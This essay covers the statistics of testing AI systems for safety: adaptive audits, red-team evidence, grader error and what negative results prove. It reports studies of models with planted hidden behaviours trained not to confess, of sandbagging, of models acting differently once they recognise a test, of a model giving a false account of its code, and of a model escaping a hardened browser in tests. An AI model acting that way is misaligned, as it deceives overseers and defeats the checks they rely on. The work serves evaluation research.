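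Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests, but to half of all requests that use a certain kind of role-play. A tester who discovers this and then sends only such role-play requests will record a harm rate of about 50%, while one who never thinks of role-play may record zero. Neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use. *CART* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that uses each result to help choose the next test. On every model with results from both methods, the system found more failures and a higher average risk than a fixed set of prompts did. The difference came from the choice of cases, since the models were the same.

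Red-teamers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such rates often fail to support claims that one system is safer than another. The rate is meaningful only if testers state what counts as success, which distribution of harmful requests they care about, and what the attacker may do. Studies also count successes differently. If an attack works on 1% of attempts, a tester who allows 50 attempts per request and counts the request as a success if any attempt works will report a rate of about 40%.

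### The model's null and the auditor's null

Zhou and colleagues want to let an auditor choose her cases by any rule, so they test for a *failure mode* rather than the system's overall average score. A failure mode is a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of all use and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold q. In their experiments, ε is 5%. If q is an accuracy of 85%, a group that large is a failure mode when the system fails on more than 15% of it.

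The *model's null* is that the system has no failure modes, so rejecting it means the system is not robust. The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases or, more exactly, that every group she chooses to test from case m onwards is a failure mode. Rejecting it means the system has passed this audit.

The model's null hypothesis covers every possible group of sufficient size, including groups that nobody could describe. This makes the hypothesis stricter than it looks for a system that always gives the same answer to the same input. If wrong answers make up more than 0.75% of use, someone could in principle group them all with enough right answers to reach 5% of use, and that group's failure rate would be above 15%. By contrast, a system that fails at random on 10% of attempts at every input has no failure modes, because its failure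 rate is 10% in every group.

The definition also misses rare catastrophic failures. If a backdoor produces a catastrophic reply to 1 request in 10,000, the failure rate among the worst 5% of requests is still only 0.2%. A system can therefore be "robust" in this sense and still contain the kind of fault a red team most wants to find. An auditor could choose a much smaller ε or a stricter q, but would then need more cases.

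### Betting on her own choices

The auditor tests each null with an e-process, betting on cases she selects. Suppose q is 85% and she bets against the model's null that the failure rate is 30%. Each failure doubles her wealth, and each success multiplies it by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. She declares the system not robust when her wealth reaches 20, which happens if she sees five failures in the first seven cases or seven in the first 16.

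The auditor may follow any hunch about which group to test next. If the null hypothesis is true, every group that makes up at least 5% of use fails at most 15% of the time, so the bet is fair or unfavorable to her whichever of these groups she picks. However, she must pick the group first and then draw a case from it at random. If she writes a prompt that she already knows will fail, she is testing a group far smaller than 5% of use, and the limit on false alarms no longer applies.

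That condition is hard to meet when the auditor has no stock of real requests and has to write her own. Zhou and colleagues advise her to describe the result as applying to her way of generating cases. A failure she finds is real, but the group it comes from may be smaller than ε. If she finds none, that result applies only to her own version of how people use the system.

The bet on 30% works poorly if the failing group has a failure rate of 16% or 90%, so Zhou and colleagues let the auditor revise the rate after each case, using only earlier results. Because she loses money while still learning where to look, they also have her divide her money in advance among bets that start at different times, rather than place it all on the first case. A bet that starts after she has found the failing group carries none of the earlier losses, but it starts with only a small part of her money.

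To test her null hypothesis, the auditor waits until case m and then bets that the system will do well on the groups she chooses. If she bets on a failure rate of 5%, each success multiplies her wealth by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each failure cuts it to a third. The system passes after 27 successes if it has no failures, and each failure raises the number of successes it needs by about ten.

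Zhou and colleagues' second theorem shows why the auditor has to wait. They prove that before case m, no anytime-valid test can reject the auditor's null more often than its error limit, even when the null is false. Imagine two auditors who test the same groups up to case m − 1. At case m, one starts testing a failure mode and stays with it, while the other never finds one. A test that sees only the earlier cases gets the same data from both. With a 5% error limit, it can wrongly pass the system at most 5% of the time with the first auditor, so it can pass the system at most 5% of the time with the second.

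The paper reports conclusions from as few as 20 observations, but its thresholds allow failure rates of 15% or 17%. If the tolerated rate were 1%, a pass would require at least 299 cases without a failure after the budget, even if the auditor bet everything on seeing no failures.

### What a pass proves

At most one of the two nulls can be true, because if the auditor is going to settle on failure modes, then failure modes exist and the model's null is false. Zhou and colleagues' third theorem follows from this. As with the paired tests of "safe" and "unsafe", the auditor can run both tests at the full 5% level, and the probability of rejecting a true null is still at most 5%.

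In the paired tests, at least one null was always true, so every wrong verdict counted towards the error limit. Here, both nulls are false when the system has a failure mode that the auditor's strategy will not settle on. Rejecting either null is then formally correct, even if the rejection passes the system. The theorem therefore limits false alarms for any auditor, but it limits false certification only for auditors who would have found the failure.

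For a pass to mean that the whole system is robust, the first theorem requires the auditor's strategy to be *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that if a failure mode exists, she eventually tests only groups that perform below the threshold. For such an auditor, the two nulls become exact opposites as m grows without limit, because she can settle on failing groups only if a failure mode exists, and consistency guarantees that she will if one does.

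The simplest consistent strategy is to sample at random, train a model to predict where the system fails, and test where it predicts the worst performance, provided the predictions become accurate with enough data. Algorithms that balance testing suspicious groups against exploring neglected ones can work with fewer cases.

The theorem doesn't specify how large a budget is enough, though. Suppose an auditor begins with 40 random cases and the failing group makes up 5% of use. There is a 13% chance that none of her cases comes from that group, and a 40% chance that at most one does. Even if her strategy is certain to find the failure eventually, it may have no evidence of it after 40 cases. Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger m when the stakes are high or the failure may be rare. They also suggest matching m to the number of cases a typical user might try, which is reasonable for a claim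 about ordinary users but provides little evidence about an attacker who will make thousands of attempts.

An auditor's search can also become less thorough as it succeeds. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs in which the attacks aimed at a given behaviour lost 37% to 39% of their diversity by the twelfth round, while the success rate remained above its starting level. The decline was smaller among attacks of similar length, and the experiment's error margins are only nominal because the stopping time depended on the data. A search that narrows this way works well for showing that a system is not robust, but it is a poor basis for assuming that the auditor would eventually have found every failure.

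### Tests on science questions and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues first tried their method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They did not use a real model's answers. They assigned each type of question a probability of a correct answer, which let them know whether a failure mode existed. The threshold was 85%, the budget m was 40, and each audit could use up to 250 cases. They ran 100 simulated audits for each setting:

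| Simulated system | Accuracy on chemistry | Failure mode? |
|---|---|---|
| Large degradation | 25–40% | Yes |
| Medium degradation | 50–75% | Yes |
| Small degradation | 60–77% | Yes |
| No degradation | 92–96% | No |

The main auditor was a program that retrained a small set of neural networks after every case to predict where the system would fail. It was given the text of the questions but not their subject labels. Of its four betting strategies, the one that both revised the failure rate and spread its bets over different starting times detected failures most often. An auditor who knew the failing group in advance could reject the model's null hypothesis after only 15 to 25 cases.

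Two simpler auditors did much worse. One sampled evenly across the known types of question. The other used 30 extra questions before the audit to plan where to look, and never updated that plan. Both often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, because the systems did pass those audits, but warn that readers may conclude the systems are robust.

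When the system had no failure mode, all the auditors usually passed it, and none raised a false alarm. The better auditors needed more cases to pass it because they kept finding the groups where it performed worst. The experiment was also easy because chemistry makes up 42% of the questions. It cannot show how often the auditor would find a failure confined to 5% of them, the smallest group the definition covers.

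The second test used a real system, a language model pipeline that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, for a total of 2,268 comparisons. Overall, the pipeline agreed with the experts 88% of the time, above the 83% threshold. But agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the categories, and 11 of the 28 fell below the threshold.

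In 40 repeated audits of up to 400 comparisons, the same way of betting again detected the failure most often. The auditor received only numerical representations of the text, but it learned to sample categories with low agreement more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. Only an auditor given the weak categories in advance needed fewer cases.

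Each category makes up 3.6% of the comparisons, so no single category is large enough to be a failure mode, but the worst two together are. The pipeline had to have a failure mode under the definition, because each comparison had a fixed outcome and 12% of them were wrong. The experiment was therefore a fair test of whether the auditor could find an existing failure, but it did not test for false alarms.

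### Why weak auditors pass more systems

In the simulations, less capable auditors passed faulty systems, and passed good ones sooner. The arithmetic of the bets makes this unavoidable. Suppose a system fails on 40% of one group of requests, which makes up 10% of use, and on 2% of the rest. The threshold is a failure rate of 15%, so the system has a failure mode. Three auditors place the bets described above, on failure rates of 30% and 5%, with these typical results:

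| Cases the auditor chooses | Failure rate she sees | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Only from the failing group | 40% | "Not robust" after about 19 cases |
| At random from all requests | 5.8% | Pass about 73 cases after the budget |
| Never from the failing group | 2% | Pass about 34 cases after the budget |

The worst auditor passes the system in less than half the time the random one takes. If a developer chooses and pays the auditor, there is an incentive to audit this way. A larger budget does not help if the auditor uses it on easy cases. A stricter error limit does not help either, because passing the system does not formally count as an error.

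A certificate of this kind must therefore include the auditor's identity and method, and the reader needs independent reason to believe that the auditor would have found a failure if one existed. Zhou and colleagues treat the auditor as a black box and leave measuring her quality to future work.

### When a failed attack is evidence

Kaur provides a way to calculate how much an auditor's strength matters. Suppose a red team attacks a model and fails. The result favours "safe" over "unsafe" by the factor

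(1 − elicitation rate on safe models) / (1 − elicitation rate on unsafe models),

where the *elicitation rate* is the probability that the red team obtains an output that counts as harmful. This may happen with a safe model too, for example if the scoring rule counts chemistry that anyone can find in a textbook. Since a whole campaign counts as one trial, the team can repeat the trial only by starting again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of earlier results.

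Kaur compares two procedures that both succeed against 90% of unsafe models. The first succeeds against 10% of safe ones and the second against 85%. The table adds two more for comparison:

| Rate on unsafe models | Rate on safe models | One failed campaign favours "safe" by | One successful campaign favours "unsafe" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
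| 30% | 1% | 1.4 | 30 |

Five failed campaigns with the second procedure favour "safe" by a factor of 7.6, which is still less than the factor from one failed campaign with the first. If a red team reports only its 90% success rate on unsafe models, readers can't tell which of the two procedures it used. The team in the last row rarely succeeds against unsafe models and almost never against safe ones, so its successes are strong evidence that a model is unsafe, but its failures are almost no evidence that a model is safe.

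Kaur uses this to defend skilled red-teaming. A single failed campaign with rates of 90% and 10% provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts, if the prompts are used to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate half as high. But the rates are illustrative, and Kaur has not measured them for any real procedure. The two results also concern different hypotheses, so the comparison does not mean that one campaign can establish a harm rate below 1 in 1,000.

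Repeating a good procedure looks extremely powerful on paper, because five failed campaigns at rates of 90% and 10% would favour "safe" by 9^5, or about 59,000. This assumes that each new campaign has a fresh 90% chance against any unsafe model. Suppose instead that 2% of unsafe models have a fault that no campaign with these tools can expose, while the overall success rate remains 90%. The factor for five failures then falls to about 30, and no number of further failures could raise it above 50, since any extra campaigns would share the same blind spot. (It would eventually decline, because even a safe model is unlikely to resist a long series of campaigns that each have a 10% chance of success.)

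### Measuring an auditor's strength

Kaur recommends estimating the elicitation rate on unsafe models with a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The rate on safe models is harder to estimate, because someone first has to establish that a model is safe. An upper limit on that rate is enough for a cautious calculation.

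*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of planted failures so far. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess it. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

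With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With its best tool, which used a second model to generate varied openings for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. The training method mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents describing their behaviour, with the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% on models trained on example conversations, with the stronger training. Success also varied by behaviour. With chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17.

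All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Even if the agent never made this mistake, one failed investigation with the best tool would favour "no hidden behaviour" by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.58), or 2.4. On the hardest models, the factor is 1.3, using the average success rate. These results suggest that a single clean report from such an agent is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

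Human auditors have been tested less. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, a result consistent with a true detection rate as low as 25%. In another exercise, auditors who could only query the models could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

Certifying an auditor is the same statistical problem as certifying a model, with "this auditor is weak" as the null hypothesis. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor detects at least 90% of a certain kind of planted failure, she would have to find 29 out of 29, all independent and drawn at random from that kind. Finding 14 out of 14 would show only that she detects at least about 81%.

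It is harder to tell how well an audit detects real failures than planted ones. Anthropic's researchers tested their auditing agents on planted problems before using them on models such as Claude 4, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. But planted problems include only failures that somebody has already thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their test models may be too easy to audit, because narrow training could leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training. The measured detection rate will also be too high if the real target behaves differently when it detects a test. In an analysis for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the writer doubts that the assessments then in use would, on their own, reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

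Software testers have looked for measures that need no planted faults. *STADS* (2018) treats *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, like an ecologist's search for new species. If the search has almost stopped finding anything new, little remains for that search to discover. The estimate assumes that the chance of finding each kind of fault stays about the same, but an adaptive search keeps changing it. *STADS* found that the resulting bias was large early in a campaign and shrank later, so it would still be a problem for an auditor with only 40 cases. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that ecologists can correct for some adaptive searches by weighting what they find, but the weights depend on the probability of having tried a given prompt, which a human red-teamer could seldom state.

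Two auditors can also estimate what share of failures each detects by working separately and comparing their findings. Biologists use this *capture–recapture* method to count animals, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes its use for software faults. Suppose one auditor finds 12 failures and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The first auditor found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that she detects about 60% of all failures. If so, her 12 failures imply a total of about 20, of which the two auditors have found 16.

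The calculation assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. Auditors with similar training and tools tend to find the same easy failures and miss the same hard ones, so their findings overlap more and both auditors appear more thorough than they are. If the system also had 20 failures that neither auditor could find, the estimated total would still be 20.

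## From test results to behaviour in deployment

A certificate from any of the methods described so far puts an upper bound on how often one system, given requests from one source, produces replies that one grader records as harmful. The system may do harm much more often after release. The evaluator can calculate the effect of some causes of this difference but can only guess at the effect of others.

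### Harms that the grader misses

Suppose a grader flags 60% of harmful replies and never flags a harmless one. If the recorded harm rate is below 1%, the actual rate is below 0.01/0.6, or about 1.7%. To certify an actual rate below 1%, the evaluator has to show that the recorded rate is below 0.6%, which takes 498 trials without a flag instead of 299.

The 60% is also an estimate. If it comes from 50 replies that people judged harmful, of which the grader flagged 30, the true share could be as low as 47%, and the bound on actual harm rises to 2.1%. Each of the two estimates can be wrong 5% of the time, so this bound holds with only 90% confidence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that most evaluations with an AI judge report only the share of replies the judge approved, without a confidence interval, although the judge's errors generally bias that share.

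The people who label the replies make mistakes too. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), comparing a judge with fallible human labels measures how well it agrees with the humans, not how often it is right. Suppose the labellers recognise 80% of harmful replies, and the judge flags 60% of the ones they recognise. If the judge misses everything that the labellers miss, it catches 48% of all harmful replies. The study offers a correction for known human error rates, but it assumes that the judge is no more likely to err on replies that the humans got wrong, and replies that mislead people may well mislead the judge.

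A judge may also do worse on a new system than on the one used to measure its accuracy. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so evaluators cannot generally apply rates measured on one agent to another. If a judge catches 60% of an old model's obvious failures but only 20% of its successor's subtler ones, a recorded failure rate of 1% for the successor could mean an actual rate of 5%. The study's protocol corrects the scores only where the labelled examples cover the new agent's behaviour, and otherwise reports a range.

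### Prompts that fail together

An evaluator writes 50 templates, makes ten prompts from each, and sees no harm in any of the 500 replies. If the prompts were independent trials, this would rule out harm rates above 0.6%. But prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together. With k prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, N prompts are worth about

N / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

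independent trials. For a correlation of 0.5, that is 500/5.5, or about 91 trials, and 91 clean trials rule out only rates above about 3.2%.

The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only approximate for a clean record. If each template has its own harm rate, the exact bound at a correlation of 0.5 can be anywhere from about 1.1% to 3.0%, depending on how those rates vary, so the approximation is slightly cautious here. More prompts from the same templates would hardly help. With 100 prompts per template, the evaluator would have 5,000 prompts but only as much information as about 99 independent trials would give. Using 500 prompts from 500 unrelated templates would give as much information as 500 independent trials.

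*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of AI judges, built 96 code problems from eight templates with 12 settings each. It notes that zero failures in 96 gives an upper bound of about 3.07% on the failure rate and "does not certify zero risk". That bound assumes the 96 problems are independent. If results within each template had a correlation of 0.5, the 96 problems would provide about as much information as 15 independent trials, and the bound for new problems of the same kind would be about 18%.

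A common remedy is to resample whole groups. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) calculates its confidence intervals by resampling its 162 tasks 10,000 times, keeping all the records from each task together. This works when the data contain some errors, but when they contain none, the interval has zero width, as the usual one does. The evaluator would then do better to count each template as a single trial, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% for 50 templates with no errors.

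### Requests that the test does not cover

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies when results on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. It starts with a system that works in many environments, such as different languages, and an evaluator who wants to know its failure rate in each.

If the environments have nothing in common, an evaluator can do little better than test each one separately. Certifying a harm rate below 1% in each of 100 languages would take 299 clean trials per language, or 29,900 in total. A mixed sample of 299 requests would contain only about three in each language. A system that gave harmful replies to half the requests in one language, and to none in the others, would have an overall harm rate of 0.5% and would give no harmful replies in that mixed sample 22% of the time.

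If the environments overlap, the evaluator can use importance sampling to reduce the number of trials. She draws requests from one common pool and weights each result by how common the request is in a given environment relative to the pool. The number of trials needed depends on how extreme the weights have to be, which Wu and colleagues measure by the *χ²-radius*, V. V is small if some pool resembles all the environments at once. The number of trials grows in proportion to 1 + V and to the logarithm of the number of environments. If every environment uses half of the pool's requests, all equally often, each weight is either 0 or 2, and 1 + V is at most 2. For 100 environments that share no requests, 1 + V is 100. The evaluator can calculate the weights only if she knows how often each request occurs in every environment.

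Wu and colleagues also consider claims about every possible input, such as that a program always adds correctly. They prove that even for simple logic circuits, no practical number of queries can reliably distinguish a perfect system from one with many failures. In the proof, the failures occupy one block of consecutive inputs at a random position. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs, and a million queries, however chosen, will miss a block of 275,000 failures at least three-quarters of the time. This is consistent with the bounds on harm rates, because 275,000 failures are only 1 input in 4 million.

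The negative result does not hold for every kind of system. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether an odd number of selected bits are 1. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests detect a wrong one 99.9% of the time. They expect the negative result to hold for neural networks but have not proved it.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies harmful triggers that are rare in tests but common in use. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. Let ε be the share of test cases that contain a trigger, δ the share in deployment, and L the extra probability of harm when a trigger is present. An evaluator who sees m random test cases and tries to estimate the harm rate in deployment will be wrong,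 on average, by at least

(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

for either a safe model or an unsafe one that differs only on triggers. Suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test cases and a tenth of real use, and always cause harm. With 1,000 test cases, the average error is at least 2.3 percentage points. About 90% of such tests contain no trigger at all, so a model that does harm in a tenth of its real uses leaves the same record as one that never does. Finding at least one trigger with 95% probability takes about 30,000 cases.

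An evaluator who can put an upper limit on the mismatch between test and use can still make a claim about the harm rate in use. If no kind of request is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most five times the rate in the test. This correction multiplies with the others. The 500 clean prompts from 50 templates gave a bound of 3.2%. Correcting for a grader that catches 60% of harms raises the bound to 5.4%, and allowing for a fivefold mismatch then raises it to 27%.

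Srivastava also proves a bound for evaluators who choose each query based on earlier replies. If the triggers are scattered at random, every new query has the same small chance of hitting one, regardless of the earlier replies. But random triggers are on average just as rare in use as in tests, so in the example above the guaranteed error falls to about 0.002 percentage points. To make triggers common in use and still impossible to find, Srivastava has to assume a secret cryptographic key that exists only in the deployment environment. A model with such triggers has a deliberately planted backdoor, and Srivastava says that the bounds do not imply that typical models contain anything similar.

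To get around these limits, the paper proposes a probe that reads the model's internal state and detects when a trigger is active. For a probe that is right 90% of the time, both with and without a trigger, the paper's formula requires about 1.5 million samples from real use, and as many from tests, to estimate the harm rate to within one percentage point. The exact figure is uncertain because the proof of the formula still contains an abandoned earlier version. An evaluator who had samples from real use could instead score the replies directly, and by the same inequality about 18,400 would be enough.

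### Capabilities that nobody has drawn out

Some safety claims are about what a model can do, for example that it cannot break into a computer. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi frame the evaluation of such a claim as a one-sided test of whether the model's success rate is below a threshold. They find that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

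Even a large test measures only what the model achieved with the prompts, tools and number of attempts that the evaluator gave it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can therefore set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Its main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of memory error) in a security benchmark. Another project gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software and tools around it, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

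Suppose an evaluator had certified, with the original tools, that the success rate was below 10%. Her certificate would have been correct for those tools but useless against anyone with better ones. She could leave a margin for improvement. The jump from 5% to 71% is a factor of about 14, so to claim a rate below 1% she might require a rate below 0.07% in the test, which takes about 4,250 trials without a single success. Even that margin could be too small, because the next improvement may be larger than the last.

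The usual reply is that evaluators should try harder than any attacker could. They can test a version without safety training, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. If the model still can't do the task, an attacker who can only use the released product probably can't make it do so either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people, where evaluators only have to match what people can get the model to do, but they doubt that current evaluations achieve this. The evaluators would have to think of every method an attacker might use, and the developer would have to keep the model's weights secret, since anyone who stole them could do the same fine-tuning. A state with large resources might still outperform the evaluators.

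Elicitation results are less reassuring when a model acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator found. Fine-tuning can counter a model that underperforms on purpose, but it needs examples of success to train on, and there are none for an attack that nobody has invented. Strong elicitation can therefore support an upper bound on what a particular kind of attacker could achieve, but not on what the model could do in all circumstances. An adaptive audit has a similar limit, since it certifies a system only relative to the auditor's skill.

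### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test doesn't measure how it behaves in deployment. A model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, when a good result would reveal a dangerous capability. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats sandbagging as a possibility, and says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

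According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with how the same models handled similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

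All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The difference seems to have come from how the models interpreted the test. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when their reasoning identified the right goal, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately match real ones.

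An informal experiment found a difference in the more worrying direction, with models cheating less when told they were being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

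How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute on two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

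Anthropic now also looks inside the model for signs that test awareness has shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema objects that the company did not report whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Other research does not settle the matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before. In another, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then got it to behave as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activations.

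More trials cannot remove a difference of this kind. They narrow the uncertainty about the harm rate in the test, but if the rate in use is different, they produce a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Suppose a model never does harm when it recognises a test, behaves as it would in real use when it does not, and never mistakes real use for a test. A clean record then gives these bounds on the harm rate in use:

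| Share of tests the model recognises | After 299 clean trials | After 29,956 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 99% | no useful bound | 1% |
| 100% | no bound | no bound |

If the evaluator knew that the model recognised at most 90% of tests, she could compensate by running ten times as many trials. But she does not know the share, and she cannot estimate it from clean trials, because a harmless model and one that recognises every test would produce the same results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

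Developers are trying to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real transcripts. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested, even when the test is based on real conversations. Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that when OpenAI trained models not to scheme, their covert misbehaviour became rarer but their awareness of their situation increased, so part of the improvement may be due to recognising the test. It proposes an audit that limits the evaluator's claim to what the evidence still supports after accounting for this recognition.

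### What a single failure proves

A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety if the grader missed harms, the prompts were closely related, the test left out some requests, or better elicitation could have revealed failures. Even with all of these problems, a failure that was reproduced and correctly scored still proves that harm is possible.

Some recorded failures, though, are the grader's mistakes. Suppose a system gives harmful replies to 1 request in 1,000, and the grader catches 60% of them but also flags 1% of harmless replies. In 10,000 replies it will flag about 6 harmful ones and 100 harmless ones, so someone has to read the flagged replies before drawing conclusions. That person can also dismiss them too quickly. When peralice skimmed the few runs in which a grader had marked Fable 5.2 as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong because the model gave an innocent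 account of its work. A closer look showed that the account was false and that the code did something materially different.

A genuine failure may also depend on conditions that users never meet. The test may have run without a filter that the product has, or with a tool that it lacks. The failure then shows what the model can do, but the released system might still block it. A failure is harder to dismiss on the grounds that the model treated the situation as a test. In OpenAI's comparison, the models did worst when their reasoning misidentified the purpose of the test. Their reasoning also mentioned being tested in up to 23.5% of the real cases, so the same mistake could affect actual users.

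## How release decisions use negative results

Many of the safety findings that developers publish are negative, in that the developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability or has "no evidence of" one. In statistical terms, "cannot rule out" means failing to reject the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, and "no evidence of" means failing to reject the hypothesis that it is safe. Both statements are true of an untested model, but they lead to different decisions, because a developer has to take precautions if it cannot rule out danger and may proceed if it merely has no evidence of it.

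### What developers presume

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, defines a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then unreleased. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September 2026, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system in supervised tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did meet the threshold. The stricter controls were therefore in place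 before OpenAI reached a firm conclusion.

OpenAI began to treat Astra as possibly Critical only after strong results, rather than presuming that every model was Critical until tests showed otherwise. It had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". Because the presumption of danger depended on evidence, it would not protect anyone against a model whose early tests were too weak to raise suspicion.

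For biology, the company uses both presumptions in the same document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares its scores on four tests with cutoffs based on how well human experts do:

| Test | Questions | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
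| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit lab knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. On the tacit knowledge test, this moves Astra's score from well below the cutoff to well above it. Because three of the four scores are above their cutoffs, OpenAI treats the model as High "precautionarily", though it says laboratory studies might change the conclusion. The fourth score is only just a negative result. If each of the 108 questions is an independent trial, a model whose true score was exactly 54% would score 45% or less about 4% of the time.

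Biology also has a Critical level, for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering cycle without people. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. OpenAI calls the cutoffs preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra came closest on predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly, where it scored 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. This approach presumes a model is safe unless it does well on the tests. That is defensible if very few models could reach the Critical level, but a mistake there would also do the most damage.

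Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports several findings as an absence of evidence. Anthropic sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round the model's safeguards). How reassuring the jailbreak finding is depends on how likely the testers were to find such a jailbreak if one existed.

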